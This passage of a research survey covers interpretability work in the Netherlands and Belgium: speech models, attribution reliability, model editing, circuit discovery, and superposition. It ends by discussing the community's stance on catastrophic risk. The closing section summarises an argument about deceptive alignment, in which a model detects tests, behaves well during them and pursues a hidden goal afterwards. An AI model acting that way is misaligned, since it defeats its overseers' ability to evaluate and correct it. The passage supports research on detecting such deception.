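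The researchers then silenced the cue in the recording. The wav2vec 2.0 models became much less confident in the right spelling, while Whisper's confidence hardly changed. When they blanked out the written cue in Whisper's decoder and left the sound intact, its confidence fell sharply.

The evidence is strong because the context-mixing scores agree with a test that changes the input. Whisper still has to process the sound of "les" to write it, so the finding concerns only how information about the plural gets from "les" to the noun. Mohebbi received an outstanding paper award for this work at EMNLP 2023, according to Interspeech's *Slot 3 Tutorials* (2025).

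### Sentence structure or just words

While French spelling provides a test of one grammatical link, *Wave to Syntax* by Shen and colleagues tested speech models for the structure of whole sentences, using about 24,600 utterances from audiobooks and 27,500 spoken picture captions. One probe predicted how many levels of nested phrases a sentence has. The other used a trainable form of representational similarity analysis to test whether sentences with similar syntax trees also have similar hidden states.

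Both probes found some syntax in every speech model, most of it in the middle layers, but less than in the text model BERT. Larger models and models fine-tuned for transcription scored higher. In the self-supervised models, scores dropped in the last layers, which specialise in predicting sound. Scores did not drop in the last layers of a model trained to match speech to pictures.

Syntactic knowledge is difficult to test for because the words in a sentence indicate much of its structure. A sentence with "because" or "which" probably contains a second clause, so a probe can estimate the depth of its syntax tree without knowing how the words fit together. Shen and colleagues therefore compared the models with a plain list of the words in each sentence, and concluded that most of the syntactic information was linked to the words.

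The 2026 study returned to this problem by running the probe backwards. Instead of predicting a property from the hidden state, it predicts the hidden state from many properties at once, then leaves one out:

contribution of syntax = U(all properties except syntax) − U(all properties)

U is the share of the variation in the hidden states that the prediction doesn't explain. If U is 0.60 with all the properties and 0.63 without syntax, syntax contributes 0.03 that the words and the other properties can't supply. All contributions are on the same scale, so researchers can compare syntax with, say, the speaker's identity.

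Shen and colleagues report that syntax and words each contribute independently to what speech models encode. But they define syntax broadly, including a word's position and the length of the sentence, neither of which requires any grammar. They also acknowledge that their method can't show whether a model uses what it encodes.

### Sounds that depend on their neighbours

English words can begin with "tr" and "sl" but not with "tl" or "sr". When people hear a sound halfway between "l" and "r", they tend to hear "r" after "t" and "l" after "s". De Heer Kloots and Zuidema (2024) tested wav2vec 2.0 for the same bias in *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models*. They synthesised syllables that changed from "lih" to "rih" in 11 steps and put different consonants before them.

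In the version fine-tuned for transcription, "r" became more probable than "l" at step 4 on the scale from "l" to "r" when the sound followed "t", but only at step 6 when it followed "s". The researchers also measured whether the network's hidden state for the ambiguous sound was closer to that for a clear "l" or a clear "r". The bias appeared around the fourth transformer layer. A network trained without any text showed a weaker bias. Neither an untrained network nor one trained on non-speech sounds showed a clear bias, so the bias must come from exposure to speech. The evidence covers only one pair of sounds in two synthetic voices.

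Neighbouring sounds can change a word's pronunciation. People often say "clean pan" as "cleam pan" because their lips are already closing for the "p", but listeners still understand "clean". In *Perception of Phonological Assimilation by Neural Speech Recognition Models*, Pouw, de Heer Kloots and colleagues (2024) tested whether wav2vec 2.0 also recovers the intended word.

In tests with 48 recordings per condition, the model wrote "clean" more often in phrases like "cleam pan" than in phrases like "cleam spoon", where the "s" would not turn an "n" into an "m". It still made the correction in 40 percent of the phrases like "cleam spoon", probably because "cleam" is not a word. The researchers therefore tested pairs of real words, as in "a quick rum picks you up", where the speaker may have meant "run". The model corrected these far less often, though still somewhat more when the next sound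 could explain the change.

An earlier sentence about starting the day with a burst of activity helps people consider the word "run". It did not help the model, which gave the "n" an average probability of 0.14 after that sentence and 0.17 after silence. The earlier sentence had no effect on Whisper either.

Probes showed that when the model wrote "clean", its early and middle layers represented an "m" and only the later layers an "n". The model also wrote "thim packet" as "thin packet", but kept "thim" in "thim leaflet". To find the cause, Pouw and colleagues copied parts of the network's activity from the first phrase into its run on the second. Copying the output of an early feed-forward layer at the "p" was enough to change "thim" to "thin". Copying it for the whole of "packet" had no larger effect, so in this case the model needed only the next sound. The feed-forward layers behaved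 similarly in several other examples, but different attention components mattered in different examples, so the study doesn't establish one mechanism for all such corrections.

### What training on Dutch adds

Most speech models learn mainly from English or from many languages at once. *Comparison of Self-Supervised Speech Pre-Training Methods on Flemish Dutch* (2021) examined whether the language of the training data matters more than the amount. For *What do self-supervised speech models know about Dutch?* (2025), De Heer Kloots, Mohebbi and colleagues trained a wav2vec 2.0 model on 831 hours of Dutch, including conversations, interviews and audiobooks. They compared it with three existing models of the same design: one trained on 960 hours of English audiobooks, one on 100,000 hours of European Parliament debates in 23 languages, and one on 600 hours of sounds other than speech.

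They then fine-tuned all four on 78 hours of transcribed Dutch. The table gives the share of words each model got wrong on three of the five tests:

| Pre-training | Read speech | Conversations | News and telephone calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 10.4% | 65.6% | 25.2% |
| Many languages | 12.7% | 78.8% | 37.2% |
| English | 21.5% | 84.4% | 53.1% |
| Sounds other than speech | 43.5% | 94.9% | 75.7% |

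The multilingual model did worse than the Dutch model, even though it was trained on 4,500 hours of Dutch, over five times as much. But those hours were parliamentary debates, so the comparison can't separate the effect of language from that of speaking style. The researchers think that training on conversations explains part of the Dutch model's lead.

The Dutch model's hidden states also showed an advantage, but its size depended on the method. Trained probes identified 37 Dutch speech sounds more accurately in the Dutch model. A test without training, which checks whether two examples of the same sound lie closer together than two different sounds, showed a much smaller advantage. The information specific to Dutch may occupy a small part of the hidden state, where a probe can find it but where it has little effect on an overall comparison.

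In a follow-up study, *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, De Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026) examined when such knowledge appears. They trained six models on the same Dutch recordings and tested them throughout training for nine kinds of structure, from raw sound to syntax. After about 10,000 training steps, one wav2vec 2.0 model outscored a network trained on other sounds on most linguistic measures. It took about 25,000 steps to do so on parts of speech and about 50,000 on the grammatical links between words.

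Syntax developed last in all six models, though the gaps were smaller in those trained to predict labels derived from an earlier model's hidden states. Syntax requires information from a longer stretch of sound than words do, which alone could explain the delay, so the order doesn't show that a network has to learn words before it can combine them. De Heer Kloots and colleagues suggest suppressing word forms during training to see whether syntax still develops.

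### Stress, or the start of a word

In spoken Dutch, "canon" (a body of cultural works) and "kanon" (a cannon) differ only in stress, which falls on the first syllable in "canon" and the second in "kanon". In *Word stress in self-supervised speech models*, Bentum, ten Bosch and Lentz (2025) tested whether a wav2vec 2.0 model pre-trained on 128 languages captures such differences in stress. They trained classifiers to decide whether a vowel was stressed, using two-syllable words from sentences read aloud in Dutch, English, German, Polish and Hungarian.

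Of the four transformer layers the researchers tested, layer 17 gave the stress classifiers their best results in every language, much better than loudness, pitch or length did. Classifiers did worse on languages they had not been trained on. Grouping the languages by classifier performance put Dutch, English and German, where the position of stress varies from word to word, in one group, and Polish and Hungarian, where it is fixed, in the other.

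The results for Polish and Hungarian are hard to interpret. All the two-syllable words in those languages counted as stressed on the first syllable, so a classifier could get every one right by detecting which vowel comes first. Bentum and colleagues mention word boundaries as a possible confound. This confound could also explain the split between the two groups of languages. The evidence from Dutch, English and German is better, although 75 to 84 percent of the words in those languages also have first-syllable stress.

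### When attributions disagree with themselves

Karen Livescu of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago was scheduled to give a keynote at Interspeech 2025 on what interpretability can and can't do. According to the abstract, in *Keynote Speaker Announcement* (2025), it can be hard to tell whether interpretability methods achieve any of their goals. A team from Tilburg and Groningen found good reason for this doubt in the case of feature attribution.

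Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025), in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, fine-tuned nine copies of wav2vec 2.0 on each task, changing only the random start. The tasks were to identify the speaker's gender, the speaker, or the content of a spoken command. All the copies were right at least 99 percent of the time on average and nearly always agreed. A reliable method should therefore highlight much the same parts of a recording in every copy. For two copies i and j, the agreement is

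(parts in the top 20 percent for both i and j) / (parts in the top 20 percent for i)

If a recording has 100 frames and the two copies share 12 of their top 20, the score is 0.6. Ranking the frames at random would give about 0.2.

Most combinations of method and input stayed below 0.6. Integrated gradients generally did best but did not exceed 0.5 on most tasks. LIME was often barely better than random. The researchers expected averaging the scores within each word to smooth out small differences, and were surprised that it did not help.

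Removing whole words from the recording worked much better, but only for the spoken commands. A command like "turn on the lights" depends on a few words, so the copies cannot differ much, whereas a speaker's gender is audible almost everywhere in a recording.

Shen and colleagues advise against applying standard methods to speech without adapting them. They recommend directly removing the relevant words when a task depends on particular words, and using methods designed for speech for other tasks. Even a reliable method must also pass a separate test of faithfulness.

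Their measure assumes that nine equally accurate copies of a model rely on the same cues. For gender, one copy might use the pitch at the start of a recording and another the pitch at the end, so their attributions would differ even if both were faithful. A low score therefore shows that a user can't expect the same explanation from another copy, but it doesn't prove that any one copy's explanation is wrong.

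### Separating the words from the voice

An attribution for speech may also highlight the word "fine" in a recording of an angry speaker without showing whether the word or the tone affected the model's output. *Post-hoc Disentanglement of Textual and Acoustic Features in Pre-trained Speech Encoders* (Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues, 2024) splits each hidden state into a part for text and a part for sound, leaving the original model unchanged.

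They used an information bottleneck, a small network that has to perform a task while passing on as little information as possible. For each entry of its output, it produces a mean μ and a spread σ, and training draws the actual value at random around μ. The quantity to minimise is

task error + β × Σ ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

An entry with μ = 0 and σ = 1 is pure noise, so it carries no information about the recording and adds no penalty. One with μ = 2 and σ = 0.5 adds a penalty of about 2.3. The network therefore keeps information only if it reduces the task error by more than the penalty it adds. β rises gradually from 0.1 to 1 during training.

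1. The first bottleneck learns to transcribe speech, from 17.4 hours of recordings. Since the voice doesn't help with spelling, it drops out. The result is the text part.
2. The second learns another task, such as recognising emotions, and receives the finished text part for free. It has no reason to pay for the words again, so it keeps only the sound that helps with the task.

The order matters, because a network that learned emotions first would keep both words and tone. Probes then tested what each part contained. These are the results for a large wav2vec 2.0 model already fine-tuned for transcription. The first column gives the word error rate and the others give accuracy:

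| | Words wrong | Loudness | Pitch | Gender | Speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 100% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 4% |
| Original hidden states | 14% | 56% | 80% | 100% | 98% |
| Text part | 15% | 25% | 26% | 51% | 6% |
| Sound part, for emotions | 100% | 33% | 37% | 66% | 27% |
| Sound part, for speakers | 99% | 55% | 79% | 100% | 100% |

After the separation, the text part supports transcription almost as well as the original and reveals almost nothing about the voice. The sound part for emotions also loses much of the information that identifies the speaker, which could help protect privacy. However, a probe can still pick the right person out of 24 more than six times as often as chance.

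Mohebbi and colleagues also used the two parts for attribution, by recording which frames the emotion classifier weighted most. Weights for the sound part matched peaks and dips in loudness better than integrated gradients did (0.41 against 0.20), and weights for the text part matched emotional words better (0.15 against 0.05). This makes the weights more plausible, since people expect loudness and emotional words to matter. It doesn't show that the weights are faithful to a classifier that uses the original hidden states, because the new classifier learned from the separated parts.

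## Editing models and finding circuits, 2021 to 2026

In Amsterdam, Ivan Titov's group and later Michael Hanna worked on changing models, whereas most of the speech studies only examine what a model contains. Such changes can test what information a model uses, and they can also correct facts that the model learned wrongly or that have gone out of date.

### Changing one fact

BART, a language model trained further to answer questions from memory, gave the capital of Namibia as "Namibia". The mistake comes from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but nobody can look up which ones. Retraining the whole model to fix one answer takes a lot of computation, and a few steps of ordinary training on the correct answer, "Windhoek", may make other answers wrong.

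De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, trained a second network, KnowledgeEditor, to work out the correction. It reads the question x, the model's current answer y and the desired answer a, and outputs a change to the weights θ:

θ′ = θ + g(x, y, a)

During training, the editor should

minimise L(θ′; x, a), while keeping Σ KL(before, after) ≤ m over other questions

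L is small when the edited model gives the desired answer a high probability. KL, the measure from PECoRe, compares the model's predictions before and after the edit. Whenever the editor succeeds on more than 90 percent of the facts, the researchers multiply the limit m by 0.8, which makes it stricter as training goes on.

A single weight matrix in such a model can hold hundreds of thousands of numbers, so the editor starts from the gradient that ordinary training would use and learns how much to scale and shift it for each row and column.

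The researchers tested the editor on BART and on a BERT model that judges whether factual claims are true. These are the results for BERT:

| Method | Fact changed | Other answers kept | Rewordings also changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, first layer only | 100.0% | 99.4% | 42.2% |
| Ordinary training, all layers | 100.0% | 87.0% | 95.6% |
| Editor with a limit on the size of the weight change | 99.1% | 45.1% | 99.0% |
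| KnowledgeEditor | 98.8% | 98.1% | 82.7% |
| KnowledgeEditor, also trained on rewordings | 98.5% | 98.6% | 95.3% |

Ordinary training either changes the model's answer to one wording of the fact and misses the others, or changes too much. The limit has to apply to the model's answers because, as the third row shows, even a small change in the weights can alter more than half of the other predictions.

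De Cao and colleagues also suggest using the editor as a probe, because the weights it changes may show how a model stores facts. In BART the changes were concentrated in a few places, especially the bottom layer and the weights that compute queries and keys, so the editor mostly changed where the model attends. They call this analysis very limited, and they are right to be careful, because an edit might work by steering attention away from the old fact without changing the weights that store it.

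Other editing methods soon overtook KnowledgeEditor. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) suggests that KnowledgeEditor failed on an editing task with Wikipedia text because of its simple pattern of rows and columns. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, concludes that networks that predict weight changes generally can't handle very large models, except for the method introduced in the 2021 paper.

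### Five units that flip a verb

The next study returned to the Wikipedia-trained LSTM in which Lakretz and colleagues had found two units that carry grammatical number. They had switched off one unit at a time by setting it to zero, which misses units that matter only in combination. Testing every combination is impractical, since there are more than 118 billion ways to choose four units out of 1,300. Setting a unit to zero also may not disable its function.

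De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, adapted DiffMask to hidden units, so that training chooses both which ones to overwrite and their new values:

ĥ = (1 − m) ⊙ h + m ⊙ b

Here m is 1 for a unit that the method overwrites, and b holds the new values. Training searches for a small set of units that, when overwritten, make the other verb form more probable than the original without changing the model's other predictions much.

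Overwriting about five units at the subject switched the verb between singular and plural in 88.8 percent of cases, and overwriting about three units at every word did so in 99.3 percent. So shifting a hidden state towards the wrong grammatical number causes mistakes, which the 2018 intervention had not tested.

Of the two units from the earlier study, unit 776 appeared in all 25 runs of the second experiment and unit 988 in only 44 percent. Two units that Lakretz and colleagues had not reported also appeared in every run. Several sets of units can apparently produce the same effect, so the method doesn't identify a unique mechanism. It also uses extreme values. To make a verb singular, it sets unit 776 to −1.00, the lowest value a unit in an LSTM's hidden state can approach, and the model may rarely reach that value by itself.

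### How GPT-2 picks a later year

Units that flip a verb are only one part of a computation. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) looked for a whole circuit, from the relevant input words to the prediction. Hanna works at Amsterdam's ILLC but did this study in a programme run by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation in California.

They tested GPT-2 small on sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a two-digit number above 32. They scored it by adding up the probabilities of all later years and subtracting those of the start year and earlier years. The score averaged 81.7 percent over 10,000 sentences, so GPT-2 small mostly gets this right.

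The model has 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11. Each contains 12 attention heads, which calculate attention in parallel, and one feed-forward network. To find out which of these components matter, the researchers made a second version of every sentence, changing the war's start year to 1701. A component that receives "01" will favour any year after 1701, including wrong answers such as 1715.

Their method, path patching, sends the "01" version along one chosen path while the rest of the model processes 1732. For example, the output might receive layer 10's contribution as if the war had started in 1701, while layer 11 still receives the 1732 version. If the score drops, that direct path matters. Simpler kinds of patching change everything downstream of a component, so they can't separate its direct effect from its effect through later layers.

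They worked backwards from the output. The feed-forward networks in layers 8 to 11 mattered most, along with one attention head in layer 9. But a feed-forward network only sees its own position in the sentence, so something has to bring it the start year. More patching led to seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9. The researchers then looked at where these heads attend and used the logit lens to see which years each component makes more likely. The circuit seems to work like this:

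1. The attention heads look back at "32" and copy it to the end of the sentence.
2. The feed-forward network in layer 8 passes information on to the later ones. Patching its direct path to the output lowered performance by 14 percent, and patching its paths through later networks lowered it by 39 percent.
3. The networks in layers 9 and 10 raise the years above 32.
4. The network in layer 11 raises roughly the first 50 years after 32, which keeps the war to a plausible length.

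To test the whole circuit, they gave the "01" version to everything outside it. The score was still 72.7 percent, nearly nine tenths of the original. When they instead gave "01" to the circuit and the real year to the rest, the score fell to −36.6 percent, so the model favoured wrong years. This is good evidence that they found the right components.

How those components compare two numbers is less clear. None of the 3,072 neurons in layer 10's feed-forward network does it alone. Each makes some years more likely and others less likely, and the combined effect of the ten most important neurons is a rough "greater than". The hidden states also represent the start years in order, which could help with the comparison but can't fully explain it. When the researchers removed all the information about the year that a linear formula could extract from the attention heads' output, the score only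 fell to 64.7 percent.

The circuit also handles some other prompts, such as one about the price range of a piece of jewellery. It fails on "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", where GPT-2 uses the same components and picks a later year instead of an earlier one. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism somewhere between memorised answers and real arithmetic, which seems fair because the model can find a larger number but not a smaller one.

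### Attribution patching

GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between components, and testing each one means running the model again. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, describes a faster way, from a project begun at Anthropic. It uses gradients to estimate what patching would do. For a connection from component u to component v, the estimate is

score(u, v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∂L/∂(input of v)

Here zᵤ is u's output on the normal sentence, z′ᵤ is its output on the altered one, and L is an error that rises as the model does worse. The first factor measures how far the signal would move, and the second measures how steeply the error changes with it. Two forward runs and one backward run of the model give the scores for all connections at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy report in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that this method beat the existing automatic ones.

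The estimate can be wrong because the gradient only describes the slope at the normal sentence. Suppose the error is max(0, 2 − z), and z is 4 on the normal sentence and 0 on the altered one. Patching would raise the error from 0 to 2. But at z = 4 the slope is zero, so the estimate is (0 − 4) × 0 = 0 and the connection looks useless. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind also found two kinds of failure that make attribution patching miss important components, and proposed fixes for both.

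Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, borrowed a remedy from integrated gradients. They blend the two sentences in m steps and average the slopes along the way:

score(u, v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L/∂(input of v), measured at z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)

In this formula, z and z′ without a subscript are the numbers that represent the words of the two sentences. With m = 5, the setting they chose, and an activation that moves evenly from 0 to 4, the slopes in the example are −1, −1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average of −0.4 gives an estimate of 1.6, much closer to the true value of 2.

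Earlier studies had judged such methods by how far their circuits overlap with ones that people had found by hand. Hanna and colleagues measured faithfulness instead, in the way that the 2025 BlackboxNLP shared task later did, on six tasks with GPT-2 small:

| Task | Plain attribution patching compared with the new version |
|---|---|
| Matching a verb to its subject | Plain version completely unfaithful below 1,000 connections; the new one is far better |
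| Naming a word's category ("diamonds, and other…") | Plain version only halfway at 2,000 connections; one variant of the new one fully faithful |
| Naming a capital's country | New version at least 0.2 more faithful at every size |
| Picking a later year | New version about 0.1 more faithful in small circuits |
| Gendered pronouns after job titles | Both somewhat worse than real patching in small circuits |
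| "When Mary and John went to the store…" | Both stuck near 0.6, where real patching passes 0.8 |

On verbs, the plain method scored the connection from the input words to the first feed-forward network too low, and the circuit fails without that connection. So the new version is clearly better, but the last row shows that it can't fully replace patching. A faithful circuit may also be incomplete, for example because it leaves out components that work against the right answer.

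They also found that the overlap between two circuits does not reliably show whether the tasks share a mechanism. The circuits for word categories and for capitals shared 58 percent of their components. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task.

### circuit-tracer and the open tools

These circuits consist of whole attention heads and feed-forward networks, each of which has many functions. Single neurons are no easier to label, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A likely cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

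In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic described a way around this, and in May the company released it as free software. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski built the circuit-tracer library in the company's fellowship programme, where Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey mentored them. Decode Research connected the library to Neuronpedia, a website where people can trace circuits without writing code. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues presented the library in their paper *circuit-tracer* at the 2025 BlackboxNLP workshop.

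The library replaces each feed-forward network with a transcoder, a much wider network that learns to give the same output from the same input. A transcoder often has 32 times as many features as the layer has dimensions, and training keeps nearly all of them at zero for any given word. That makes it easier to say what each one responds to. The library also freezes the attention weights at the values they had in the run. Each feature's input then becomes a plain weighted sum, and as *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) puts it in a formula, the effect of feature s on feature t is

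A = aₛ × w

where aₛ is how active s is and w is the strength of the link. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 3 and its link to an "Austin" feature has a strength of 0.5, it adds 1.5.

Hanna and colleagues repeated an example from Anthropic on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model produced "Austin", and the circuit behind this answer ran through features for Texas. They then multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set features for California, taken from a sentence about Oakland, to ten times their normal value. "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30 percent, and "Austin" fell from 44 to 9 percent. The model seems to work out the state first, though changes this large are weak evidence of how much it normally depends on these features.

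Freezing attention also means that the graph can't show why the model attended to "Dallas". Whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce appears in the graph as error nodes, which nobody can interpret and which sometimes carry much of the signal. Each graph covers one prompt, and people still have to label most of it by hand.

Others have started to fill these gaps. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, report that the group OpenMOSS has added interpretable attention to the graphs, so far for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is another open library for training transcoders and building graphs. Hanna and Ameisen have used such circuits to study whether models plan their rhymes, according to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025). They count it as planning only if the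 model represents a word before writing it and that representation affects what it writes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traces only the 7,500 most influential features, because larger graphs barely fit in memory.

The library handles models with up to 14 billion parameters, whereas earlier open tools handled at most 2 billion. The models most people use are still far larger.

### Measuring superposition

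*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure how much superposition a network has. Such a measure would be useful if superposition is why neurons are hard to read. Three of the four researchers work at the University of Amsterdam.

They first train a sparse autoencoder, which is like a transcoder except that it reproduces its own input. They then work out each feature's share p of the total activation over many samples, and calculate

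H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, F = e^H, ψ = F / N

F is the effective number of features and N is the number of neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and four features. If each feature has a quarter of the activation, F is 4 and ψ is 2, so the layer has twice as many effective features as neurons. If one feature has 85 percent of the activation and the others have 5 percent each, F is 1.8 and ψ is 0.9, which counts as no superposition.

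Bereska and colleagues tested the measure on 100 small artificial networks whose true features they knew, and it had a correlation of 0.94 with the right values. In real networks the count depends on how the autoencoder was set up. If the penalty on active features is too weak, larger autoencoders split the same features into ever finer ones. Bereska and colleagues therefore sensibly advise comparing networks only under identical settings. The paper gives two different counts for one layer of the language model Pythia-70M, about 5,600 effective features in the text and 10,000 in a figure.

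They used the measure to test an idea about adversarial attacks, which fool an image classifier with changes too small for people to notice. If features overlap, an attacker might disturb one by changing another, so training a network to resist attacks should reduce superposition.

The result depended on the task and the size of the network. The number of effective features rose to as much as double when networks had to tell two kinds of image apart, but fell by up to 60 percent with ten kinds. It also fell in networks with 8 hidden units and rose in those with 512. The researchers conclude that a network with spare capacity adds features as a defense, while one without has to drop some.

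The Amsterdam results rule out the simple claim that robust training always reduces superposition. The researchers go too far in presenting them as evidence against the view that superposition causes vulnerability. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) found a correlation of about 0.99 between superposition and vulnerability in small artificial networks. Both results can be true, because superposition may make a network easier to attack while a large enough network becomes robust in other ways. The Amsterdam results come from image classifiers, so they don't show how language models would behave.

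### Two communities and one word

Much of this work is called mechanistic interpretability, but people disagree about what the term means. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four uses. Strictly, it means finding the causal steps inside a network that lead from input to output. More loosely, it means any study of a network's internals. Some people use it for a particular community's research, and others for all interpretability research.

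Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" at OpenAI in 2020 for work on image models. Most interpretability research on such models then meant highlighting the pixels that mattered, and Olah wanted a name for a different approach. When Olah's colleagues moved to Anthropic and turned to language models in 2021, researchers had already been studying the internals of language models for five years. Many people who followed Olah's colleagues into this work came from outside language research, often because they thought AI might threaten human existence. Until mid-2023 this community mostly published on blogs and forums, and some members argued against publishing at all because it might speed up dangerous AI. Many language researchers didn't know the community existed.

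When the two communities met, the language researchers complained, with some justification, that the newcomers were reinventing their work. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the older community with probes, attention analysis, studies of single neurons and checks by intervention, and several of the examples they cite come from Amsterdam and Tilburg. Nanda, in his guide to the field, credited activation patching to a 2022 paper, though two groups had used it in 2020.

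The safety researchers take credit for the aim of reverse-engineering a network like a computer program, and for studying how components work together in circuits. Nanda also wrote that their field "feels distinct" because of its culture and research taste, which is hard to check. The claim about circuits has merit. Lakretz and colleagues had traced how a few units interact in 2019, but path patching and attribution patching, both developed by safety researchers, made this practical for transformers. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who belong to the older community but discussed their paper with Olah and Nanda, credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular.

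In 2024 they wrote that the two sides were drawing closer but that safety researchers still avoided the specialist language venues. BlackboxNLP had held a panel on the subject in 2023 to attract them. Since then the divide has clearly narrowed. The 2025 BlackboxNLP workshop had a shared task on circuits and a paper on circuit-tracer co-written with Anthropic staff. InDeep's masterclass at Deloitte that December covered mechanistic interpretability, and Zuidema gave a talk on applying it to transformers that predict time series, according to InDeep.

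Hanna's work draws on both language research and AI safety research. The 2024 paper on faithfulness came from a language research institute, used an idea from the older work on attribution to repair a method from Anthropic, and had support from an OpenAI fellowship and an AI alignment grant from Open Philanthropy. But Hanna alone accounts for a large share of the Amsterdam side of this exchange. Researchers can also use the same methods for different reasons, since someone can trace a circuit for "greater than" without any view on whether AI is dangerous.

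## How these researchers have dealt with catastrophic risk, 2023 to 2026

Many AI safety researchers look inside neural networks because they think advanced AI could cause a disaster on a very large scale, possibly including human extinction. The Dutch and Belgian researchers who do similar work rarely give this reason. This doesn't show that they reject such risks, since they may have no interest in the subject, or may worry about it privately while writing papers about language.

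### Stated aims

InDeep's plans don't mention catastrophe, and individual projects generally don't either. *Interpreting the methods that interpret language models* (2026), a doctoral thesis that Fokkens supervised at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, is about the reliability of explanation methods. Sandro Pezzelle, who worked with Hanna on the faithfulness of circuits, has a post in "Responsible AI" at Amsterdam but describes his subject as language in humans and machines. Zuidema's current interests include the societal impact of AI and "concept bottlenecks", according to BrIAS. Angela van Sprang, a PhD candidate whom Zuidema co-supervises, is interested in interpreting models for "applications in society", according to ILLC. Concept-based models could help people oversee AI systems, because a supervisor can check a named concept, but neither profile mentions this use.

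The Belgian groups have mostly worked on concrete harms. The Leuven shields keep a simulated car from crashing, and the Antwerp explanations can expose discrimination by a bank. This is safety research in the ordinary sense, and the groups do not suggest that humanity is at stake.

Hanna's case shows that a project description with no safety aim is weak evidence that a researcher is uninterested in safety. *Michael Hanna*, a profile from ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, describes a doctoral project on whether language models acquire the same linguistic knowledge as people, and gives no safety aim. Yet in a programme run by an AI safety organisation, Hanna studied how GPT-2 picks a later year, and an AI alignment grant supported the later work on circuits.

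Some people also keep quiet on purpose, so silence can hide either concern about catastrophic risk or doubt about it. In *Dutch AI Safety Coordination Forum*, HenningB and Herbert (2023) asked Dutch safety groups what was holding them back, and one answer was that catastrophic risk was a taboo topic in the media. Three years later, some scientists would support a public letter against extinction claims only anonymously, according to its writers, because they feared trouble on campus.

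Participation in safety research is another measure of engagement. The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* has 27 authors, none of whom lists a Dutch or Belgian university. This suggests that the Dutch and Belgian groups are not central to the network that produced it. It is not evidence of what the absent researchers believe, or of much else, because author lists depend heavily on who knows whom. Of the 27 authors, 12 belong to Oxford or the company Martian, and no French or Scandinavian university appears either.

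The review's short history of probing cites work from 2015 to 2019 by several groups but none from Amsterdam, where researchers proposed diagnostic classifiers in 2016. This omission suggests that the distance is mutual.

### The Amsterdam safety review

The clearest exception is *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, by Bereska and Gavves (2024) of the University of Amsterdam. They argue that understanding the inside of AI systems could help prevent catastrophic outcomes as the systems become more powerful and harder to understand.

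Bereska and Gavves want mechanistic interpretability to recover a model's whole computation, ideally in a form as explicit as an outline of a computer program. Most Dutch work on language is less ambitious and uses minimal pairs, attribution or probes. But they draw on it, citing Jumelet on the limits of behavioural tests and Hanna's "greater than" study for an example of a circuit.

Their safety argument is strongest for deceptive alignment, which they still described as hypothetical in 2024. A model that has learned a goal its developers didn't intend, and can tell when they are testing it, might behave well in every test and pursue its own goal afterwards. More tests of the same kind wouldn't expose the problem. But the model would need some internal computation that distinguishes a test from real use, and a researcher who could read that computation might detect the problem.

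Bereska and Gavves see uses for interpretability at every stage:

- Before training, developers could choose designs that are easier to understand.
- During training, they could watch for early signs of misalignment, or for a new ability that hasn't yet affected the model's behaviour.
- After training, they could check whether a model is honest, screen it for deception, and find and erase dangerous knowledge.

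Some safety researchers argue that training might produce a model with a goal of its own. An actual example would be more convincing than the argument, and might persuade companies to adopt stricter safety rules and race each other less.

Other benefits are more speculative. If a model has an internal representation of human values, developers might be able to make it pursue those values by redirecting its internal search towards them. Or they might use a powerful model only as a "microscope", extracting what it has learned about the world without letting it act. Many of the sources for these ideas are essays from safety forums, and nobody had shown that either idea would work on a powerful model.

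Bereska and Gavves write that interpretability may help with dangers that arise inside one model, such as deception or a sudden jump in ability. They think it may help less if many systems together push the economy in a direction that harms people, since there may be no single faulty model to find. They therefore also want research on governance and complex systems. They add that how useful someone finds interpretability depends largely on which of these disasters that person expects.

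They also describe ways the research could do harm. It could make AI more capable before anyone knows how to make it safe. They concede that interpretability had done little for capabilities until recently, but point to exceptions such as new network designs inspired by the study of attention heads. If researchers automate interpretability so that it works on larger models, AI systems might use it to improve themselves. Some researchers therefore recommend publishing selectively.

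The same methods can also be misused. A technique that removes private data from a model could remove facts that a government dislikes, and knowledge of a model's weak points helps attackers as well as defenders. The third danger is overconfidence. People may trust a system because somebody has produced an explanation of it, or may fund interpretability when other safety research needs the money more.

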